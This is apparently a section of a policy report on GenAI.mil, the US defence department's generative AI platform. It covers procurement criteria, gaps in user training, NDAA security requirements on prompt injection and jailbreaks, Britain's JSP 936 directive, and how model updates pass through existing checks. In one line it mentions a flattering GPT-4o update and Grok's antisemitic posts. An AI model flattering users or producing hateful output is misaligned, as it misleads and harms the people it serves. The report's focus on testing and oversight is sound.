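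The strategy also changed what Responsible AI means. According to GAO, it specifies that Responsible AI should use models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses, and it makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. Neither requirement measures how often a model makes mistakes.

In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. His argument has some force even for safety, because recent models resist prompt injection much better than those of a year earlier. If the department spent six months approving each model, its staff would always be using one that is easier to attack than the newest.

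But a rival's progress is a better reason to rush a drone than to rush software for travel forms. Delaying an office chatbot by two weeks would do the department little harm, while a bad update could reach more than a million users in one day. In their September letter, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons made the related complaint that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

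Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since tests show users where a system works and where it doesn't. GAO notes that the department adopted these principles partly to get AI into use faster, on the theory that people use tools they trust.

### What users learned at the launch, and what training exists

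The first days of GenAI.mil offer some support for that theory. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports interviews with service members and officials about a week after the launch. They said the department had told them not to upload personal data but had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until somebody explained which jobs it was for. Others didn't know who could see their prompts or how long the system kept them.

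The most specific complaint was about the stored web content that Gemini uses by default. Users can turn this off, but a defence official said nobody had trained them to and the average user wouldn't know the setting existed. An officer could therefore ask about an Army regulation and get an answer based partly on a website, without knowing she could turn web content off. Five minutes of training could fix this, or an administrator could change the default for everyone.

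Most of these people spoke anonymously, and their complaints describe December 2025. The department's launch announcement had promised all employees free training, but some of these people may have spoken before it reached them. The training seems to have spread slowly, since by Parameter's figures only about 2% of the first 1.2 million users had taken it. Some of the others will have been trained by their own units or on earlier tools, which that figure may not include.

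The defence act for fiscal 2026 should reach more people, because it gives the department a year to add the security risks of AI to the cybersecurity course that all staff must take annually. The course is a sensible place to explain hidden instructions, but it may not teach an analyst to check a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo.

Michael Aaron Cody, who writes on defence policy, doubts that training can solve the problem. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy in Focus), he argues that people grow less cautious with a pleasant, convenient tool, and that no one can use a course or accreditation to predict how millions of users will behave. He is probably right that users grow careless over time, though he offers no measurements from GenAI.mil. His argument is weaker against training that teaches a single fact, such as where to find the web setting.

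### What Congress requires

Congress authorises defence policy and spending each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil opened. It gave the department until mid-June 2026 to adopt a security policy for AI systems that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and model tampering, among other threats. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring. A separate provision calls for security requirements that the department can put in its contracts with AI suppliers.

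The act comes closest to requiring tests of behaviour in its orders to a new team under the CDAO. The team must produce a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. GenAI.mil will have been open for about two years by then. The method's value will depend on what it includes, and the team could satisfy Congress more easily with a form on which suppliers describe their own tests than with a set of military questions for every model to answer.

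The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 is not yet law, so its AI provisions are not yet binding. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By 17 November, the two chambers had not yet agreed on a single text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle it together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, so the timing depends on a much larger debate about spending.

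If Congress doesn't finish the bills before 3 January 2027, they lapse and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers will have to start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He has called for "standards, and rules of the road" for military AI, so he may ask for more testing than the current chairmen have.

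### Britain's directive

The UK Ministry of Defence has put more of its approval process into binding policy. Its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies across the ministry and requires each major part to have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers. The directive also covers testing throughout a system's life, including after it enters service.

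The main difference from the US tenets is that a British project has a named official who answers for any skipped step. But a directive shows only what officials should do, and a survey like GAO's might find gaps in Britain too. The system also gives most attention to the riskiest projects. A chatbot for office work would probably be rated low-risk and get less attention, but the Chinese ship incident shows that a routine-looking document can end up guiding an operation.

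### Tracing a model update through the checks

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of its model on 1 March, and the department wants it on GenAI.mil within the 30 days the strategy sets. The new weights will run on the same servers, behind the same login page. The table shows which checks would probably be repeated.

| Check | Repeated for the update? |
|---|---|
| Scans of the servers for known software flaws | Yes, on a regular schedule whether or not the model changes |
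| Hosting, encryption, access and separation of customers | Only where the update changes them |
| DISA and NSA security tests | Reported for models joining the platform, but unclear for updates |
| The supplier's own tests of behaviour | Yes, normally on the public version |
| Military questions with known answers | Only if someone has kept a set and runs it |
| User training | Only if someone revises the course |

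Replacing a model's weights can change every answer it gives while leaving almost everything that IL5 covers unchanged. So can editing the system prompt, even by a single sentence. Both kinds of change have caused trouble in public products, as with the flattering GPT-4o update and Grok's antisemitic posts. Neither change would necessarily have affected encryption or access.

The update would also apply to the 100,000 or more agents that staff have built. A clerk may have spent weeks rewording an agent's instructions until the old model filled in a form correctly. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and the clerk might not know that anything had changed.

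Thirty days is long enough to test whether a new version makes more errors than the old one, if the questions are ready. Detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 answers from each version. If a clinician needs three minutes to grade an answer, grading the new version's 2,300 would take 115 hours, or about a week for three people. Software could grade answers to questions with a single correct answer, such as a form number, in much less time.

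The testers should compare the two versions question by question, because an overall score can hide new mistakes. Suppose a supply office has 200 questions with known answers. The old model gets 190 right. The new one corrects eight of the old mistakes but misses six questions the old model got right, so its score rises to 192. The office would accept the update if it looked only at the score. But if one of those six questions is about how much fuel a convoy needs, the office should warn its staff or keep the old version for that job until the supplier fixes the fault.
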